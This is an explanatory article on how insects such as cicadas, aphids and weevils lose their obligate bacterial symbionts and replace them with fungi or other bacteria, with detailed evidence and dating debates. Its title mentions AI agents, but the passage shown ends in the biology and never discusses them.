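# Symbiont replacement in insects: how a dependent partner changes supplier, and what that implies for AI agents that depend on people

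## What does it mean for an insect to depend on a microbe?

Symbiosis is the lasting association of two different kinds of organism. In insects, the partner is often a bacterium or a single-celled fungus that lives inside the insect's body. Biologists call the microbe the symbiont and the insect its host. Many of these partnerships are nutritional, because the insect's food lacks something it needs and the microbe makes the missing substance. *Unity Makes Strength* (Gil and Latorre, 2019), a review of the field, cites some estimates that around 15 per cent of insects have such a close bacterial partner. These insects include aphids, cicadas, tsetse flies, lice, cockroaches, carpenter ants and many weevils. Mothers pass the microbes to their young, and several of these pairings have lasted for more than a hundred million years. In a number of insect groups, however, the old microbe has gone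 and a different one now fills its role, which biologists call symbiont replacement.

### What the food lacks

Animals build their proteins from twenty amino acids but can make only about half of them. They need an outside source for the rest, the essential amino acids, which is a problem for insects that drink only plant sap. Phloem sap, the sugary fluid that aphids eat, is rich in carbohydrates but low in nitrogen compounds, including amino acids. Xylem sap, the watery fluid that rises from the roots and feeds cicadas, is even less nutritious and contains mostly minerals. Blood has plenty of protein but too little of the B vitamins that many enzymes need to work. Gil and Latorre match these gaps to particular bacteria: *Buchnera* gives aphids essential amino acids and some vitamins, while *Wigglesworthia* in tsetse flies and *Riesia* in lice make B vitamins.

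Beetles also need large amounts of tyrosine, an amino acid used to harden and darken their shells, as Krüsemer, Carvalho and colleagues explain in *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont* (2026). Their hardened forewings protect them from predators and from drying out. Insects cannot make tyrosine from scratch, so beetles must get it from their food or from microbes. Cereals contain little of it, according to *Weevil Carbohydrate Intake Triggers Endosymbiont Proliferation* (2023), a study of grain weevils. A grub in a grain of rice may therefore get enough energy to grow but too little tyrosine to form a proper adult shell.

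Even insects that eat almost anything, such as carpenter ants and cockroaches, can depend on bacteria that live inside them. The genomes of these bacteria suggest that they help store and recycle nitrogen, which helps the insect through stages of life when its food supplies too little nitrogen.

The microbe rarely does all the chemistry itself. *Small genome symbiont underlies cuticle hardness in beetles* (Anbutsu, Moriyama and colleagues, 2017) reports the complete genomes of *Nardonella*, the ancient symbiont of weevils, from four weevil species. Each had only about 200 protein-coding genes. Apart from the pathway for its own cell wall, the bacterium had kept only the pathway for making tyrosine, and even that lacked its last enzyme. The team then removed symbiont-bearing organs from larvae of the black hard weevil, *Pachyrhynchus infernalis*, and bathed them in a medium containing glutamine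 marked with a heavy form of nitrogen. About half of the tyrosine that came out carried the mark, so the organs were making it there. The weevil carries out the missing last step, so neither partner can complete the pathway alone. When the researchers suppressed the weevil genes for the relevant enzymes, tyrosine production fell. In the red palm weevil, *Host-Encoded Aminotransferase Import into the Endosymbiotic Bacteria Nardonella of Red Palm Weevil* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the insect's enzymes were found inside the bacterial cells.

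### From the mother's body to the offspring

The microbes live in a dedicated organ, the bacteriome, made of specialised host cells called bacteriocytes. These cells are large, roughly a tenth of a millimetre across (Alarcón, Polo and colleagues, *Evolution and ontogeny of bacteriocytes in insects*, 2022), and carry many copies of the insect's genome. In a pea aphid, each bacteriocyte holds thousands of *Buchnera* bacteria, each surrounded by a membrane that the aphid makes, as *Ontogenetic differences in localization of glutamine transporter ApGLNT1 in the pea aphid* (2016) describes.

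The bacteriome lies beside the ovarioles, the tubes of the ovary. For most of the aphid life cycle, females reproduce without mating, and their embryos develop one behind another inside these tubes. Early in an embryo's development, when its cells form a simple layer called the blastoderm, the mother's bacteriocytes expel some of their *Buchnera*, which shed their surrounding membrane on the way out. The bacteria enter the embryo through an opening at its rear, as *Developmental Origin and Evolution of Bacteriocytes in the Aphid–Buchnera Symbiosis* (2003) describes. The embryo then encloses them in new bacteriocytes, which mature into its own bacteriome.

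*Buchnera* takes an active part in the transfer by secreting a protein, SyeA, at the moment of entry. *A secreted endosymbiont protein essential for colonizing host cells* (2025) reports that when researchers reduced the amount of SyeA, colonisation failed, the embryos developed abnormally and the aphid's cells destroyed the bacteria. The embryo's uptake of bacteria is less selective. *Cellular mechanism for selective vertical transmission of an obligate insect symbiont* (Koga, Meng and colleagues, 2012) reports that the rear of the embryo engulfs both *Buchnera* and *Serratia*, a bacterium that pea aphids can live without.

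Insects that lay eggs put their symbionts into the eggs before laying them. *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas providing novel insights* (2024) shows that in cicadas, the symbionts gather at the rear end of the maturing egg and form a compact "symbiont ball" inside it. The black hard weevil has a bacteriome only as a larva, around the front of the gut. In the adult female, its symbiont *Nardonella* lives at the tips of the ovarioles and in the developing eggs.

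Biologists call this passage from mother to offspring vertical transmission, and it ties the microbe's reproduction to its host's. A *Buchnera* cell has descendants in the next generation only if its aphid has daughters. A strain that made too little of some amino acid would stunt the aphids that carry it and decline along with them. When hosts instead pick up bacteria afresh from soil or water, several strains may meet in one body, and a strain that takes more from the host than it provides can outgrow its rivals and spread to other hosts. Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017) make this argument in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, and add that inheritance keeps each host lineage with the same microbe over many generations, so the two can adapt to each other.

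The bond has disadvantages for both partners. *Buchnera* can no longer live outside aphids, and an aphid embryo receives whatever symbionts its mother carries, good or bad. Living in small, isolated populations also makes *Buchnera* prone to genome erosion, the gradual decay and loss of its genes.

The partners that matter most for the history of replacement are these:

| Insect group | Symbiont | Main product for the host | Approximate age of the partnership |
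|---|---|---|---|
| Aphids | *Buchnera* | Essential amino acids, some vitamins | About 200 million years |
| Cicadas | *Sulcia* | Essential amino acids | Roughly 260 million years or more |
| Cicadas | *Hodgkinia* | Cobalamin (vitamin B12) | Uncertain, probably younger than *Sulcia* |
| Weevils | *Nardonella* | Tyrosine | More than 100 million years |

The two cicada bacteria are co-obligate symbionts, meaning that the insect needs both because each makes something the other does not. The ages are rough estimates, based on dates for the insect branches and on the match between the family trees of the microbes and their hosts, which shows that the two have been splitting into new species together. For *Buchnera*, published estimates range from 80–150 million years, in Sun and Li's *Host plants and obligate endosymbionts are not the sources for biosynthesis* (2017), to 160–280 million years,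 in *Mom Knows Best* (2013), a review of maternal transmission.

### How much an insect loses without its symbiont

An obligate symbiont is one the host needs to survive or reproduce under natural conditions. A facultative symbiont is one the host can live without, whether the microbe helps or harms it. Some authors, including Whittle (2021) in *Insect host control of obligate intracellular symbiont density*, also expect an obligate symbiont to be unable to live outside the host, but we can infer little about the insect's dependence from the microbe's. Gil and Latorre see no clear barrier between the two categories. The direct way to find out how much an insect depends on a microbe is to remove the microbe, usually with an antibiotic, and see how the insect fares.

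Aphids are near the severe end of dependence. In *Effects of Endosymbiont Disruption on the Nutritional Dynamics of the Pea Aphid*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2018) kept newborn pea aphids for two days on bean plants whose roots stood in a solution of the antibiotic rifampicin, then moved them to untreated plants. By day 11 the team could no longer detect *Buchnera*. The treated aphids produced no young. They averaged 1.8 millimetres long, compared with 3.3 for healthy aphids, and weighed about 65 per cent less (1.24 milligrams compared with 3.53).

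Sun and Li, who were studying where aphids get their alarm scent, saw the same sterility in two other species. On an artificial diet, green peach aphids had about five offspring each and cotton aphids about 29. When the diet contained an antibiotic, neither species had any. Lifespan changed much less. Treated green peach aphids lived 34.9 days on average, compared with 35.6 for untreated ones, and treated cotton aphids lived 38.1 days, compared with 43.3. Aphids without *Buchnera* can therefore live for weeks, but they leave no offspring.

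The result was milder in weevils. In *Biological Role of Nardonella Endosymbiont in Its Weevil Host*, Kuriwada, Hosokawa and colleagues (2010) studied the West Indian sweet potato weevil, *Euscepes postfasciatus*, a crop pest. Pest-control workers in Okinawa had learned to rear it on an artificial diet, which allowed the researchers to feed the larvae the antibiotic rifampicin. Each treatment started with 50 eggs. No adults emerged at a concentration of 0.3 per cent, and one emerged at 0.03 per cent. At 0.003 per cent, ten emerged, all free of *Nardonella*, compared with 17 on the plain diet, a difference that chance could explain.

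For the main experiment, the team placed 50 eggs on each of ten dishes, five with the low dose and five without. Among the adults they tested afterwards, 1 of 30 treated weevils still carried *Nardonella*, compared with 37 of 39 untreated ones. The team found no detectable difference in how many insects from each group reached adulthood, but the treated ones were lighter and had grown more slowly.

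The antibiotic itself might have stunted these weevils, so the researchers bred a second generation without it. They put pairs from each group on fresh sweet potato for seven days, then removed the parents and waited for the offspring. None of the ten offspring they tested from the treated line carried *Nardonella*, while all 17 from the untreated line did. As in the first generation, the number of adults did not differ detectably (p = 0.27), but the insects without the symbiont weighed less (p < 0.01) and developed more slowly. This time the team also recorded shorter wing cases and a reddish colour where normal weevils are dark. These offspring had never eaten the antibiotic, though some after-effect could still have reached them through their mothers' eggs. Researchers cannot run the same check on aphids, because an aphid without *Buchnera* leaves no second generation.

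So this weevil seemed able to do without a microbe that, by the team's figures, had been with weevils for over 125 million years. Kuriwada and colleagues were wary of that reading, with good reason. People have bred the sweet potato to be nutritious and low in toxins, but outside the fields the weevil breeds on the plant's wild relatives, where losing the microbe might be fatal. Small, slow insects may also fare badly against competitors and enemies that a plastic container keeps out. And because mothers can stock their eggs with vitamins, the full effect of losing the symbiont might appear only after more than the two generations the experiment followed.

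Dependence varies with the host. In the black hard weevil, a related insect with a much thicker shell, *Nardonella* makes the same single product, yet Anbutsu and colleagues concluded that adults probably cannot survive without it. None of the larvae they reared at 30 °C, a temperature that nearly wipes out the bacterium, became adults, though the heat itself may have contributed. When they used the antibiotic rifampicin instead, the bacteria recovered during the pupal stage in almost every insect that emerged, and the few adults that lacked them were frail and died early. The saw-toothed grain beetle, which has a different tyrosine-related symbiont, is at the mild end of dependence. *A Novel, Extremely Elongated, and Endocellular Bacterial Symbiont Supports Cuticle Formation* (Hirota, Okude and colleagues, 2017) reports that beetles whose symbiont had been removed were reddish but grew and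 reproduced normally in the laboratory.

Fisher and colleagues compared published removal experiments on 106 partnerships between bacteria and hosts, which included plants, fungi and worms as well as insects. They measured dependence as the drop in the host's fitness when the symbiont was removed. Fitness fell by 52 per cent on average when the symbiont was inherited, and by 21 per cent when the host acquired it from its surroundings. For inherited symbionts that provide nutrients, the drop was 61 per cent. Among the 54 partnerships with a usable date, hosts in older ones were not significantly more dependent, so age alone is weak evidence that an insect cannot manage without its microbe. The percentages are rough because fitness was measured in different ways, such as counting eggs or weighing adults, and most studies tested only one environment. The data also exclude partnerships so close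 that the symbiont cannot be removed, which probably makes the averages for inherited symbionts too low.

### Three meanings of escape

If dependence comes in degrees and varies with the food, then "escape from dependence" is ambiguous. It can mean that the insect loses one particular partner but still needs a microbial supplier. For example, grain weevils of the genus *Sitophilus* no longer have their original supplier, *Nardonella*, but they house another bacterium, *Sodalis*, that makes tyrosine for them.

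An insect can also lose the need for any partner. Krüsemer and colleagues name two ways this may happen: the insect moves to a more balanced diet, or it acquires genes from other organisms that let it carry out the microbe's reactions itself. An insect that has moved to tyrosine-rich food now relies on that food, whereas one with the genes makes what the microbe supplied wherever it lives.

The sweet potato weevils of 2010 had no replacement microbe, and nothing suggests that they had gained a new ability. They survived without their original microbe for two generations, with measurable harm, on a crop that farmers had improved and in containers that researchers kept warm and safe. How long they could do so on a wild plant is unknown.

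These outcomes are easy to confuse in field evidence. A survey that finds no *Nardonella* in a weevil species shows only that the old partner is absent. To learn whether the weevil no longer needs a microbe, researchers have to look for a replacement microbe, check what the weevil's food contains, and follow the weevil over generations on its actual diet.

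## Which insects have replaced a partner they needed?

Some species of cicada, aphid and weevil have lost a microbe their ancestors needed and now carry a different one. Researchers infer these replacements by comparing living species and working out what their common ancestors probably carried, since no one has watched one happen in nature.

### How biologists infer a replacement

To identify replacements, researchers first build a family tree of the host insects by comparing the same genes across many species. They then note which microbes each species carries. If nearly every branch has a certain bacterium and one small branch does not, the simplest explanation is that the common ancestor had it and the small branch lost it. Biologists call this preference for the history with the fewest changes parsimony.

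Counting changes does not always show which partner came first. Suppose there are five species: A and B are sisters, C is their closest relative, and D and E are a more distant pair of sisters. C and E carry a bacterium, while A, B and D carry a fungus. If the common ancestor of all five had the bacterium, two changes explain the pattern, one in the parent species of A and B and one in D. If the ancestor had the fungus, two changes also explain it, one in C and one in E.

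Biologists break such ties using what they know about the microbe. If mothers have handed down a bacterium since the common ancestor, its family tree should branch in the same order as the hosts' tree. If the bacterium lives only inside these insects, C and E could not have picked it up from the soil, and a lineage that has lost it is unlikely to get it back. In that case the bacterium is almost certainly the older partner.

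Detecting a swap between two similar microbes also requires the microbes' family tree. Hosts A and B both carry a fungus, but if the closest relative of A's fungus is a wild fungus rather than B's, the two hosts probably acquired their fungi separately. A list of each host's partners would not show this. Any count of changes made from the tree is a minimum, because two changes in a row on one branch look like one. Adding more species to the tree can show that an apparent single change was several.

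### Cicadas: a bacterium gives way to fungi

DNA studies of cicadas from North America, South America and Australia found two bacteria that the insects need, *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*. *Sulcia* makes eight of the ten essential amino acids, and *Hodgkinia* makes the other two, histidine and methionine, along with the vitamins cobalamin and riboflavin.

In *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas*, Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues (2018) looked for the same two bacteria in Japanese cicadas. They collected 219 adults from 73 populations, covering 24 of the country's 35 described species. They dissected out the bacteriomes and other tissues and searched them for a gene that all bacteria carry in slightly different versions. For 20 of the species, they also sequenced all the DNA in a bacteriome sample. Every species had *Sulcia*, whose family tree closely matched that of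 the cicadas, but 15 of the 24 lacked *Hodgkinia*.

This was puzzling, because *Sulcia* does not have the genes to make what *Hodgkinia* makes, and xylem sap is too poor to supply it. The likely answer was a fungus. When the team dissected cicadas without *Hodgkinia*, they saw many budding cells under the microscope that looked like yeast. A gene from these cells was most similar to the same gene in *Ophiocordyceps*, a genus of fungi that infect and kill insects. All 15 species had such a fungus.

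The researchers then went back to their sequence data and found a little fungal DNA there too. They suspect that the fungal cells' thick walls make the DNA hard to extract. A survey that relied on sequencing alone could easily have missed the fungus and reported that these cicadas lived only with *Sulcia*.

The fungus is a resident and not a passing infection. Dye-tagged probes that bind to fungal genetic material revealed it in the fat body (the storage tissue around the bacteriomes), in the outer sheath of the bacteriomes, or in both, depending on the species. In the ovaries, fungal cells sat beside *Sulcia* in the symbiont ball at the rear of the developing egg. Mothers therefore pass on the fungus by the same route that other cicadas use for *Hodgkinia*.

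To count the changes, Matsuura and colleagues built a tree of the cicadas from mitochondrial DNA, which normally passes from mother to young, and compared it with a tree of the fungi built from five genes. Explaining the two trees requires at least six replacements, three of *Hodgkinia* by a fungus and three of one fungus by another. The team expects that the real history was more complicated. None of the sampled insects carried both *Hodgkinia* and a fungus, though the two may once have shared a host.

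The nine species that kept *Hodgkinia* may not have a healthy partner either. In the six the team sequenced, the *Hodgkinia* genome appeared to have split into several versions. This form of decay may make *Hodgkinia* easier to replace.

### Evidence that the fungi descend from cicada killers

*Ophiocordyceps* fungi grow inside an insect, kill it, fill its body with a hard mass of threads and then grow a stalk that releases spores. The claim that cicadas recruited their symbionts from such fungi rests mainly on the fungal family tree. The symbionts form a cluster within the genus, and several fungi that kill cicadas fall inside that cluster or just outside it.

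The cicada *Meimuna opalifera* is the clearest example. Three other *Meimuna* species in the survey carry fungi that are closely related to one another, as expected if the three cicadas inherited them from a common ancestor. The fungus in *M. opalifera* is instead closely related to *Ophiocordyceps longissima*, which kills cicadas. The simplest explanation is that an ancestor of *M. opalifera* acquired a new fungus from that cicada-killing group.

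The tree could also fit a different history, in which some of the insect-killing fungi inside the cluster descend from symbionts that went back to killing. Matsuura and colleagues think this less likely but cannot exclude it. Even then, the cluster as a whole would probably have come from killers, since it lies within a genus of insect-killing fungi. But the number of times a killer became a partner could change. If the fungi first became harmless in one cicada and then spread to others, this might have happened fewer times than the tree suggests.

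The habits of the insects and fungi make recruitment plausible. Young cicadas spend years underground, sucking sap from roots in damp soil full of microbes. More than 30 of the roughly 240 species of *Ophiocordyceps* and related insect-killing fungi described from Japan attack cicadas. Before they kill, these fungi multiply in the insect's blood as single, yeast-like cells, which look much like the symbionts and live in similar places. Matsuura and colleagues suggest that the symbionts descend from fungi that stayed at this stage and stopped killing their hosts, though they call the idea speculative. To pass from mother to young, a mild infection would still have to get into the eggs, which they regard as a serious obstacle.

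The team also tried to grow the symbionts of 53 cicadas from six species on standard nutrient plates. Only the symbiont of *M. opalifera* formed colonies, and it did so repeatedly. Strains from three places in Japan were almost identical to one another and to the fungus inside the insects. They took more than a month at 25 °C to form colonies a few millimetres wide, which then thickened into hard mounds like the mass that an insect-killing fungus forms inside its dead host.

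This fungus therefore seems to be partway between a wild fungus that kills its host and a symbiont that cannot leave it. It lives in cicadas throughout the sampled populations and enters their eggs, but it can still grow alone. That would fit a recent arrival, as its place in the family tree also suggests. Nobody had yet checked whether it lives freely in the soil where the cicadas grow up. The failure to grow the other fungi is weaker evidence, because they might need a food the plates lacked.

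The researchers could grow the fungus, so they had enough pure DNA to read its genome. The genome is 25.1 million DNA letters long and has about 7,000 protein-coding genes, whereas a *Hodgkinia* genome is typically shorter than 150,000 letters and has fewer than 200 genes. The fungus has the genes to make all the amino acids, including the histidine and methionine that *Hodgkinia* supplied. It also has genes for making B vitamins and recycling nitrogen. Matsuura and colleagues conclude that the fungus can more than make up for the loss of *Hodgkinia*.

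Cobalamin may be an exception. As far as biologists know, fungi cannot make it, and the paper does not mention it by name among the fungus's products. These cicadas may get cobalamin from another source, or they may not need it once *Hodgkinia* has gone. The genome also shows only what the fungus could make, and the team did not measure which nutrients reach the insect. The sequenced fungus is the one symbiont that still grows alone, and fungi that have lived in cicadas longer may have lost some of these genes.

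### Later microscopy of other cicadas

Two studies from China have extended the survey. *A Study on Symbiotic Systems of Cicadas Provides New Insights into Distribution* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) examined *Karenia caelatata*, a cicada whose males lack the usual sound-making organs, and an unnamed species of *Tanna*. Both species had *Sulcia* in the bacteriomes, a fungus in the fat body and no *Hodgkinia*. The researchers found *Sulcia* and the fungus in the eggs but not in the salivary glands, gut or testes.

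The unnamed *Tanna* species is a clear case of one fungus replacing another. Its close Japanese relative, *Tanna japonensis*, also carries a fungus. The two cicadas' *Sulcia* bacteria are 99.4 per cent identical in the gene the team compared, but their fungi are much less closely related. The fungus in the unnamed species groups with two fungi that kill cicadas and with the symbionts of more distantly related cicadas.

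Matsuura's team counted three separate changes from *Hodgkinia* to a fungus and three from one fungus to another. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier count of five for the first kind of change, and their own trees show seven of the second. Because Matsuura's counts were minimums, a wider sample would be expected to raise them.

The 2023 study also shows that a survey can easily misplace or overlook a partner. Sequencing detected small amounts of *Sulcia* in some testes, but microscopy showed none living there. The researchers think bacteria from the insect's blood had stuck to the surface. The fungus was easy to miss because the dye-tagged probes gave only a weak signal. When the team added helper strands of DNA and heated the tissue slices to 95 °C for two minutes, the fungal signal became about three times as bright in *Karenia* and more than five times as bright in *Tanna*. The treatment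 made no obvious difference to the *Sulcia* signal.

*Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas providing novel insights* reports where the partners live in six cicada species, two with *Hodgkinia* and four with a fungus. The fungus lives in different tissues from the ones *Hodgkinia* occupies. *Hodgkinia* lives in the centre of each bacteriome unit, with *Sulcia* around it. In *Karenia* and *Tanna*, the fungus lives only in the fat body, outside the bacteriomes. In *Hyalessa maculaticollis* and *Graptopsaltria tienta*, it also lives in the bacteriome sheath, which is thicker in these two species than in the other four.

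The symbionts also differ in how they leave for the eggs. The bacteriocytes expel *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia* into the insect's blood, whereas the fungal cells in the fat body get out when that tissue breaks down. All of them then enter the egg through the same cells at its rear. The number of *Sulcia* cells that arrive for each fungal cell varies by species, from about four in *Tanna* to about 24 in *Hyalessa*.

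A microbe can enter the eggs without being necessary to the insect. In *Eopycna coelestia*, one of the two species with *Hodgkinia*, the bacterium *Arsenophonus* also enters the eggs, and the researchers class it as a facultative symbiont. The evidence that the fungus is necessary is stronger, because it occurs consistently in the sampled cicadas that lack *Hodgkinia* and because the one sequenced fungal genome has the missing amino acid pathways. The researchers also sorted 37 cicada species, including the six from their 2024 study, into eight arrangements of microbes and organs. None of the eight combines *Hodgkinia* with a yeast-like symbiont.

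Cicadas have so far kept *Sulcia*, but some of their relatives have lost it. An older study, which the 2024 paper cites, found a fungus in the fat body of the leafhoppers *Ledra auditura* and *Tituria angulata*, and no trace of *Sulcia* or its bacterial companion. These leafhoppers have also lost their bacteriomes, the organs that housed the bacteria.

### Aphids: two complete losses of *Buchnera*

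Almost all aphids carry the bacterium *Buchnera*. In many, a second bacterium has taken over some of its functions, but this is complementation rather than replacement as long as *Buchnera* remains. In their 2019 review, Gil and Latorre knew of only two groups of aphids that had lost *Buchnera* completely and acquired a substitute.

Some aphids in the Cerataphidini, an Asian tribe, carry a yeast-like fungus instead of the bacterium *Buchnera*. The review *Dynamics of Insect–Microbiome Interaction Influence Host and Microbial Symbiont* (2020) gives *Cerataphis brasiliensis* as an example. Mothers pass the fungus to their young. According to Gil and Latorre, an analysis of the fungus's genome found that it can make a wider range of substances than *Buchnera* and can meet the aphid's nutritional needs. Matsuura and colleagues add that this fungus, too, is related to the insect-killing fungi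 *Ophiocordyceps*, as are the fungal partners of some scale insects, planthoppers and leafhoppers.

The other group is the aphid genus *Geopemphigus*. Chong and Moran (2018), in *Evolutionary loss and replacement of Buchnera, the obligate endosymbiont of aphids*, found that these aphids have no *Buchnera* and instead carry a bacterium from a different major group, the Bacteroidetes. Gil and Latorre call it *Skilesia alterna*. Mothers pass it to their offspring, and its complete genome has pathways for making amino acids and vitamins, as *Buchnera*'s does. Its closest relatives include several bacteria that live in other insects, so it may have come from another insect, although the family relationship alone cannot show how it reached the aphids.

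Chong and Moran think a new symbiont generally has an advantage because it arrives with working genes when the old one has lost some of its own. But *Skilesia*, which passes from mother to young as *Buchnera* did, has already lost many of its ancestors' genes. Its genome is smaller than those of free-living Bacteroidetes but larger than those of other symbionts in the group.

The family trees are strong evidence that the ancestors of *Geopemphigus* and the fungus-bearing Cerataphidini carried *Buchnera*. Almost every other aphid branch has the bacterium, and its tree matches the aphids' tree. If these ancestors had never carried it, the branches around them would each have had to acquire it separately, and the two trees would be unlikely to match. The evidence that the replacement symbionts perform *Buchnera*'s function is less direct, because it comes from their genes and not from removing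 them to see whether the aphids fail.

### Weevils: different bacteria in place of *Nardonella*

Researchers infer from related species that grain weevils replaced *Nardonella* with *Sodalis pierantonius*. *Endosymbiosis morphological reorganization during metamorphosis diverges in weevils* (Maire, Chouaia and colleagues, 2020) describes *Nardonella* as the ancestral symbiont of the family Dryophthoridae, which includes grain weevils. The red palm weevil, also in that family, still has it. The simplest explanation is that the grain weevils' ancestors had it too and lost it.

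*Nardonella* and *Sodalis* are housed differently as their hosts develop. Maire and colleagues examined three red palm weevils at each of the larval, pupal and adult stages, and found that *Nardonella*'s bacteriome stayed in place as a collar around the front of the gut. The same team had earlier found that in the rice weevil, *Sitophilus oryzae*, the larval bacteriome breaks up during metamorphosis. Its cells move along the gut, where *Sodalis* enters what seem to be stem cells, and several new bacteriomes form.

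*Sodalis* has genes for a flagellum, the whip-like tail that bacteria use to swim, and for a secretion system that many bacteria use to inject proteins into a host's cells. Both sets become more active in the pupa. *Nardonella* has neither, which may be why it does not spread in this way. The rice weevil builds its adult shell in about a week, while the black hard weevil, which has *Nardonella*, was still thickening its shell 35 days after emerging. Maire and colleagues suggest that the moving bacteriome suits an insect that must harden fast. The comparison cannot show whether the new bacterium made faster hardening possible or whether the insect's way of life came first.

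Parisot, Vargas-Chávez and colleagues (2021), in *The transposable element-rich genome of the cereal pest Sitophilus oryzae*, searched the rice weevil's genome for genes that might have come from *Nardonella*, the old partner, or *Sodalis*, the current one, and found none. This does not count against a replacement, because a host need not take up its symbiont's genes. The case for a replacement therefore rests on the family tree, and Parisot and colleagues write only that *Sodalis* "probably" took *Nardonella*'s place. *Symbiotic cornucopia of the monophagous planthopper Ommatidiotus dissimilis (Fallén, 1806)* (2018) reports that relatives of *Sodalis* have also replaced ancient symbionts in some spittlebugs.

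Other weevils have also lost *Nardonella*. In the genus *Curculio*, which includes the hazelnut and chestnut weevils, the main symbiont is a different bacterium, *Curculioniphilus buchneri*. *Endosymbiont diversity among sibling weevil species competing for the same resource* (2013) describes a test of whether this newer partner has been splitting into new lineages along with its hosts. The researchers compared nine weevil species with their bacteria, using two bacterial genes. The trees from the two genes disagreed (p = 0.004), so the researchers had to test each gene separately. The disagreement probably arose because one of the sequences was only 267 DNA letters long and carried too little information.

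In that comparison, the chestnut weevil *Curculio sikkimensis* carries *Curculioniphilus*, a newcomer that is now established. Other researchers have found that the same species can also carry a close relative of *Sodalis*, the bacterium that took over in grain weevils.

Surveys can also miss *Nardonella* where it is present. *Spätzle Homolog-Mediated Toll-Like Pathway Regulates Innate Immune Responses to Maintain the Homeostasis* (2020), a study of immunity and gut bacteria in the red palm weevil, notes that several weevil lineages have lost *Nardonella* or acquired other bacteria in its place. The study did not find *Nardonella* in red palm weevils from the country where it was conducted. Maire and colleagues, using a probe specific to *Nardonella*, found it in red palm weevils from Italy. The populations might differ, or the gut study might have missed a bacterium that lives mainly in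 a separate organ. A claim of loss therefore requires searching the right tissue in several populations.

### When did the grain weevils change partner?

Published dates for when grain weevils changed partners differ by a factor of more than 600. Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues (2024), in *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, put the change at about 20 million years ago. Parisot and colleagues say the partnership with *Sodalis* is less than 30,000 years old.

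The evidence for the younger date began with a 71-year-old man who fell while clearing branches from a dead crab apple tree, and one of them pierced his hand. Doctors grew an unknown bacterium from the wound. Clayton, Oakeson and colleagues (2012), in *A Novel Human-Infection-Derived Bacterium Provides Insights into the Evolutionary Origins of Mutualistic*, named it strain HS and found that it was closely related to the *Sodalis* bacteria of insects. Apart from mobile DNA, which copies itself around a genome, almost everything in the genome of the grain weevil's symbiont was also in strain HS. The symbiont looks like a cut-down version of a similar bacterium, so researchers use strain HS as a stand-in for its free-living ancestor.

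Researchers can use silent changes, which alter a gene's DNA but not the protein it encodes, to estimate how long ago strain HS and the weevil symbiont separated. Natural selection has little effect on these changes, so they build up at a fairly steady rate. *Genome Degeneration and Adaptation in a Nascent Stage of Symbiosis* (Oakeson, Gil and colleagues, 2014) reports a silent difference of about 2 per cent between the two bacteria.

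Smith and colleagues (2013) used the same approach to date related bacteria in lice in *Phylogenetic analysis of symbionts in feather-feeding lice of the genus Columbicola*. For one gene, they converted 0.117 silent changes per site into about 73,000 years, and 0.345 into about 214,000 years. At that rate, a 2 per cent difference (0.02 changes per site) would take roughly 12,000 years to build up. For the split to be 20 million years old, silent changes would have to accumulate about 1,600 times more slowly.

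The rate is uncertain, but an error that large is hard to believe. Even if the true rate were ten times slower, the split would be only about 120,000 years old. The partnership could be younger than the split, because the ancestors of strain HS and the symbiont may have separated before either of them entered a weevil. DNA also tends to change faster in bacteria that have moved into insects, so the 2 per cent difference may have taken less time to accumulate.

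The symbiont's genome also supports a recent date. It is still 4.5 million DNA letters long, about the size of a free-living bacterium's. Oakeson and colleagues found that 1,771 of its 4,080 candidate genes, or 43 per cent, are broken but still recognisable. Over 20 million years, many more of these broken genes would probably have disappeared.

Clayton and colleagues had already looked for intact genes that the symbiont no longer needs. They ran a computer simulation that randomly damaged useless genes, and adjusted the number of such genes until the results matched the real genome. The best match had 1,530 useless genes. In their count, which covered fewer genes than the 2014 study, 1,194 were visibly broken, so more than 300 useless genes were apparently still intact. They also estimated two disabling mutations per thousand letters of broken gene, compared with 4.39 in the *Sodalis* of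 tsetse flies. If damage built up at similar rates in both, the weevil partnership is younger.

The older date is probably the age of the branch of the insect family tree that leads to the grain weevils, the genus *Sitophilus*. The replacement would have happened on that branch if all grain weevils carry *Sodalis*, their relatives carry *Nardonella*, and the grain weevils inherited today's *Sodalis* from their common ancestor. But if the genus is millions of years old and the partnership is only thousands, they cannot have inherited it that way. Different species must have acquired very similar bacteria separately, or the bacterium must have spread from one species to another.

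Both dates could also be right if they mark different events. *Nardonella* might have disappeared about 20 million years ago, and another microbe, since lost, might have taken its place in the grain weevils until *Sodalis* arrived. There is no direct evidence for this intermediate microbe, but the host tree would look the same with or without it. The genome evidence strongly suggests that *Sodalis* is a recent partner, but it does not date the loss of *Nardonella*.

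### Order, cause and the hosts that died out

The same gap affects the other insects. An evolutionary tree of cicadas can show on which branch a fungus replaced *Hodgkinia*, but that branch may cover millions of years. *Hodgkinia* may have failed first, with the fungus arriving just in time. Or the fungus may have settled in while *Hodgkinia* still worked well, so losing *Hodgkinia* later did little harm. The two may also have lived together for a long time. Each of these histories would leave the same pattern in living cicadas.

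The cause is also hard to determine, because the best evidence disappeared with the old microbe. Researchers cannot examine the last *Buchnera* in the ancestors of *Geopemphigus* to see whether it had stopped making something the aphids needed. They can study *Buchnera* only in the aphid lineages that kept it. A decayed genome in one of these living relatives makes decay a plausible cause of the loss in *Geopemphigus*, but does not show that it was the cause. A change of food plant or a chance infection might have mattered more, and the evolutionary tree would look the same.

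Insect lineages that lost a partner they needed and found no substitute would usually have died out, and so be missing from an evolutionary tree of living species. At least three cicada lineages replaced the bacterium *Hodgkinia* with a fungus, but we can't tell from such a tree whether they were the only ones to lose it or whether hundreds of others did and died out.

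## Why does an old partner become replaceable?

The usual explanation is that the old microbe deteriorates. A bacterium that has lived inside insects for millions of years has lost most of its genes, and its remaining proteins work less well than those of its free-living relatives. On this view, which Chong and Moran share, a newcomer with working genes has the advantage. The evidence for deterioration is strong, but its role in causing replacement is less certain, because the arrival of a new microbe can itself make the old one deteriorate.

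### How a symbiont's genome erodes

Genome erosion begins with genes the bacterium no longer needs. A free-living bacterium has to find food and survive changes in its surroundings, while one inside a bacteriocyte lives in a steady environment. If a copying error breaks a gene for swimming, the bacterium inside the bacteriocyte still does as well as its neighbours, so natural selection does not remove the error, an effect biologists call relaxed selection. The broken gene then gradually disappears, because bacteria lose stretches of DNA more often than they gain them.

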